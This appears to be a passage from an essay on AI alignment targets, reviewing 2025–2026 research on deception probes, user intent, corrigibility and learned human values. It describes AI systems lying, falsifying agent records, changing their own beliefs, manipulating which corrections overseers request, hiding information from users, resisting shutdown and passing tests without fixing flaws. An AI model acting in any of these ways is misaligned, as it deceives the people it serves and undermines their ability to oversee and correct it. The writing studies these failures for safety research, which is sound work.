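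Because real cases are scarce, researchers mostly train probes on lies they instructed a model to tell. As in earlier tests, random guessing scores 0.5. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored a perfect 1 on cases like their training data, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. Most of the probes did very well on the new dataset that resembled their training data, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, which involved role-play.

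A detector can have a high average score and still do poorly on the cases that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two language models. But in more than 90 per cent of the deceptive cases, the models had been instructed to deceive. The detector separated those cases almost perfectly from truthful answers, but barely distinguished uninstructed lies from truthful answers.

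A probe with a high score may still miss too many cases to serve as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a score of 0.979 for detecting falsification by agents that use software tools. When set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral steps, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of what Gemini had done. The result therefore shows that a model reading such records can recognise falsification, but not that Gemini represented its own behaviour as dishonest.

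Instruction-following is the most troublesome correlate of honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently says. This definition is a choice to have the probe track what the assistant treats as true, since the flat-earther's answers are honest by the character's own beliefs.

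In the easier test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the harder test, both answers came after the character's prompt. Another test used sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 means the probe ranked every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

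| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Character's prompt | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The first kind, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

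The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training examples separated truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its result with the characters is more informative because none of them appeared in its training. Other correlates probably remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific correlates but 0.17 with the characters.

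*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a hopeful explanation for such failures. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all these kinds at once, sycophantic lies included, did well on each of them. The model therefore has a general direction for truth, but probes trained on a narrow set of examples miss it, so designers would still have to think of each unusual kind of lie in advance.

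The general direction also may not control what the model says. Ying and colleagues found that adding a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but adding the general one made it slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. A good readout of honesty might therefore be useful for monitoring but not for retargeting.

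Honesty has an unusual loophole because lying depends on what the speaker believes. An AI can't make a lie honest by persuading the listener, but it may change its own beliefs, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done when it concluded that its real target was simulated. An AI that convinced itself that the photograph was the diamond could sincerely report that the diamond was safe.

### What the user intends

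*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives no argument for Wentworth's guess that "user intention" is easier to express in an AI's own terms than "human values". There is good reason to expect this, though, because a system that answers requests has to work out what one person wants thousands of times a day, whereas human values cover all people and situations.

The guess looks weaker for a request whose author would change her mind. Suppose the vault's owner tells the AI to sell the diamond this week to anyone who offers £100,000, and a dealer offers that at once. Meanwhile the AI has found a letter showing that the stone belonged to her late grandmother. The owner doesn't know this, and would keep the diamond if she did. Several variables in the AI's model could count as her intention:

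- what her words ask for, which is to sell
- what she had in mind when she spoke, which is also to sell
- what she would want after reading the letter, which is to keep the diamond
- what she will be content with next week, which could be a sale, provided she never sees the letter

On ordinary requests, what she had in mind, what she would want after learning more, and what she will be content with all agree, so labels from those requests fit all three. The AI can't change what she had in mind, because that is in the past, but it is now out of date. What she would want after learning more reflects current facts, but the AI can influence it by deciding what she learns and how. What she will be content with is the worst target, because it rewards the AI for hiding the letter.

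None of the experiments on harm and honesty isolates a user's intention. The strongest clue is that truth probes easily picked up obedience instead of truth. When a prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, most of the probes ranked the wrong but correctly formatted "[11]" above "(13)". Models apparently have a prominent representation of whether an answer does what the words asked. That supports Wentworth's guess for the literal reading of a request, which is the reading that leads the AI to sell the diamond.

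The AI should show the owner the letter and ask her. It would do this reliably only if it wanted her to be able to change her instructions, which is a different target.

### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is the usual name for willingness to accept correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a list of conditions that goes back to Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent:

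- shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button
- has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it
- has no incentive to press it itself
- builds only helpers and successors that also respect it
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe the idea as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that an agent with a precise version of this property shuts down appropriately, preserves the overseer's autonomy and avoids harming her.

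Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple concept behind obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be modified. He thinks people can learn it fairly easily, and that AI systems can too, at least in familiar settings. He would make it the AI's only basic goal, because an AI that also cares about protecting a diamond for its own sake has a reason to resist being shut down during a robbery.

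The main attraction of corrigibility as a target is that designers might only need to get close, because an almost corrigible AI could help correct its remaining errors. Christiano argues for this by comparing two imperfect AIs. One has slightly wrong values of its own and builds successors that share them, so the error persists. The other wants to do what its overseer prefers but has a slightly wrong idea of what that is. It still knows that she would like its idea to improve, so it helps her correct it. Harms takes a similar view, but adds that being correctable may conflict with the way capable agents pursue goals, so an almost corrigible AI could instead become less corrigible as it learns.

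Harms's own attempt to define the concept mathematically is a warning about near misses. He wanted to measure how much power a person has over what the AI does. In simplified form, the formula was

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\right]$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random, and $f(x, y)$ is what the AI brings about when the person's real values are $x$ and her actions express $y$. The formula looks reasonable, because it seems to reward an AI for responding to what she expresses.

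Suppose she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her, the other drink 0 and poison −100. An obedient AI scores 0 when $v$ and $v'$ are the same and $1 - 0 = 1$ when they differ, for an average of 0.5. Another AI obeys her only when she asks for something she doesn't want, and poisons her when she asks for what she does want. It scores 0 when $v$ and $v'$ are the same and $1 - (-100) = 101$ when they differ, for an average of 50.5. People normally ask for what they want, so this AI would normally poison her. Harms found this flaw himself, and *0. CAST* now includes a note that the formula failed catastrophically. A concept can feel simple and still be very hard to write down, although this is less of a problem for pointing to a learned version of it.

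*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) disputes the claim that errors shrink. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there, but the lake never produces the stresses of an ocean storm, which the ship has to survive after ten years of wear. An AI might face its equivalent of that storm after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

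The disagreement is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose a design has $V$ flaws that tests can reveal and $H$ that they can't, and that each round of testing and repair removes a share $q$ of the visible ones. After $n$ rounds, the number left is

$$V(1-q)^n + H$$

With 90 visible flaws, 10 hidden ones and $q = 0.7$, about 10 flaws remain after five rounds, nearly all of them hidden. If one repair in ten only teaches the AI to pass the test, about 19 remain. Christiano's argument depends on the AI helping to find the hidden flaws. Gillen replies that the AI would mostly be guessing about its own future too. He accepts that better tools improve the odds, but expects the gains to run out quickly.

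The AI could also satisfy the goal by influencing which corrections the overseer asks for and then accepting all of them. Harms considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility, and Carey and Everitt's definition rules out only "inappropriate" influence. Showing the diamond's owner the letter is appropriate and hiding it is inappropriate, but the line between information and manipulation depends partly on human values, so corrigibility is less simple than it first appears.

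Experiments so far test behaviour. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an ordinary goal and has the agent judge each action by the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goal without sacrificing anything. The agent then gains nothing by spending effort on blocking them. This method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models.

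Researchers can easily label what models say about correction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses questions such as whether a model would consent to programmers replacing its objective with a slightly different one. But a model can say yes without accepting the change. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies how changing a small model's activations affects its answers about shutdown, and warns against treating its readouts as evidence of intentions or motives.

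No published experiment seems to have shown that a model represents corrigibility separately from politeness or obedience. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

### Human values

The case for using a learned concept of human values is that models learn a great deal about morality. Language models' moral judgements are often close to ordinary people's, as Barnett argued about GPT-4. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo 3 acquires its moral directions before anyone trains it to be helpful or safe. These directions were almost fixed by the end of that early stage. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change them further. This stability would make the concept convenient to point to.

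However, Reblitz-Richardson found the directions by comparing moral texts with neutral ones, so they could represent that a text is about morality rather than which act is right. Ying and colleagues studied five kinds of truth, including ethical truth, with statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". Probes trained on these ethical statements also worked on facts and logic, so a readout of what is ethical may partly measure a broad sense of correctness.

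Both studies use clear cases, as any labelled dataset must, but people disagree about the less clear ones. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept assisted dying and 40 per cent reject it. A readout of 0.6 might mean that 60 per cent of people accept it, that it is probably acceptable, or that it is moderately good. A planner would act very differently on each meaning, yet the labels for clear cases such as murder and kindness are consistent with all three. More accurate measurement wouldn't show which meaning is right, because people disagree about whether a majority settles such questions.

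Some values are also vague. "Treat animals decently" is clear about kicking a dog, but not about editing the genes of farm animals so that they suffer less. People may have no settled view on such cases for a readout to detect. The mathematics of natural latents doesn't help much, since nobody has said which parts of the world would each contain enough information to infer the answer.

Human values change over time, which creates the same dilemma as a user's intention does. If the concept is fixed when training ends, the AI preserves the mistakes of that year, as one built in 1800 would have preserved many people's acceptance of slavery. If the concept follows whatever people come to value, the AI can satisfy it by making them value something easy to provide. Pointing to what people would value after careful thought avoids both problems in principle, but somebody has to decide which kinds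 of thinking count. If the AI defers to future people, they will still have to make that decision.

Pointing to a slightly wrong concept also looks worse when the target is human values than when it is corrigibility, because an AI with slightly wrong values has no obvious reason to want them fixed. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether that contrast is right. It might not hold if the AI had learned, as part of human values, that people want their mistakes corrected. But then the part of its values that made small errors tolerable would be very close to corrigibility.

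### Choosing a target that tolerates error

The five concepts fail in different places.

| Target | Easily confused with | Hard unfamiliar case | How the AI could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refusal | Harm of a kind absent from the labels | Make people stop minding |
| Honesty | Following instructions | Lies nobody told the model to tell | Change its own beliefs |
| User's intent | The literal request | A user who would change her mind | Change what she wants |
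| Accepting correction | Saying the right thing | An AI that has redesigned itself | Influence which corrections people ask for |
| Human values | Correctness, majority opinion | Disputed or new questions | Change what people value |

How much an error matters also depends on what the concept is for. Harm works better as a limit than as a goal. If the vault's AI has to find a good plan and discard any that might injure someone, an overly cautious readout will make it reject some good plans. An AI that tried to minimise harm everywhere would have a reason to interfere with people taking ordinary risks. A limit still fails if the readout misses an injury, so the readout needs a low rate of missed cases more than a high average score.

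The argument that mistakes are tolerable is strongest for corrigibility, but it holds only if people find out about the mistakes. An owner who believes the diamond is safe won't ask for a correction. Christiano therefore considers honesty about what is going on close to the core of corrigibility, and lying about tampered sensors its central failure. In a passage quoted by Gillen, Christiano guesses that it is usually better to work directly on eliciting latent knowledge than on corrigibility, because the difficulties are similar and the aim is clearer. This seems right for research on present models, which offer some evidence about honesty and almost none about corrigibility.

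Aiming for corrigibility leaves room for error, but a corrigible AI serves whoever controls it. Harms considers misuse a serious danger and wants such systems to answer only to wise representatives. One reader who otherwise favours his plan worries that it would concentrate power, and thinks that teaching an AI good values could produce a better world if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. The choice of target therefore depends partly on whether developers are more likely to build an AI with slightly wrong values that nobody can correct or a correctable AI that ends up controlled by people who misuse it.
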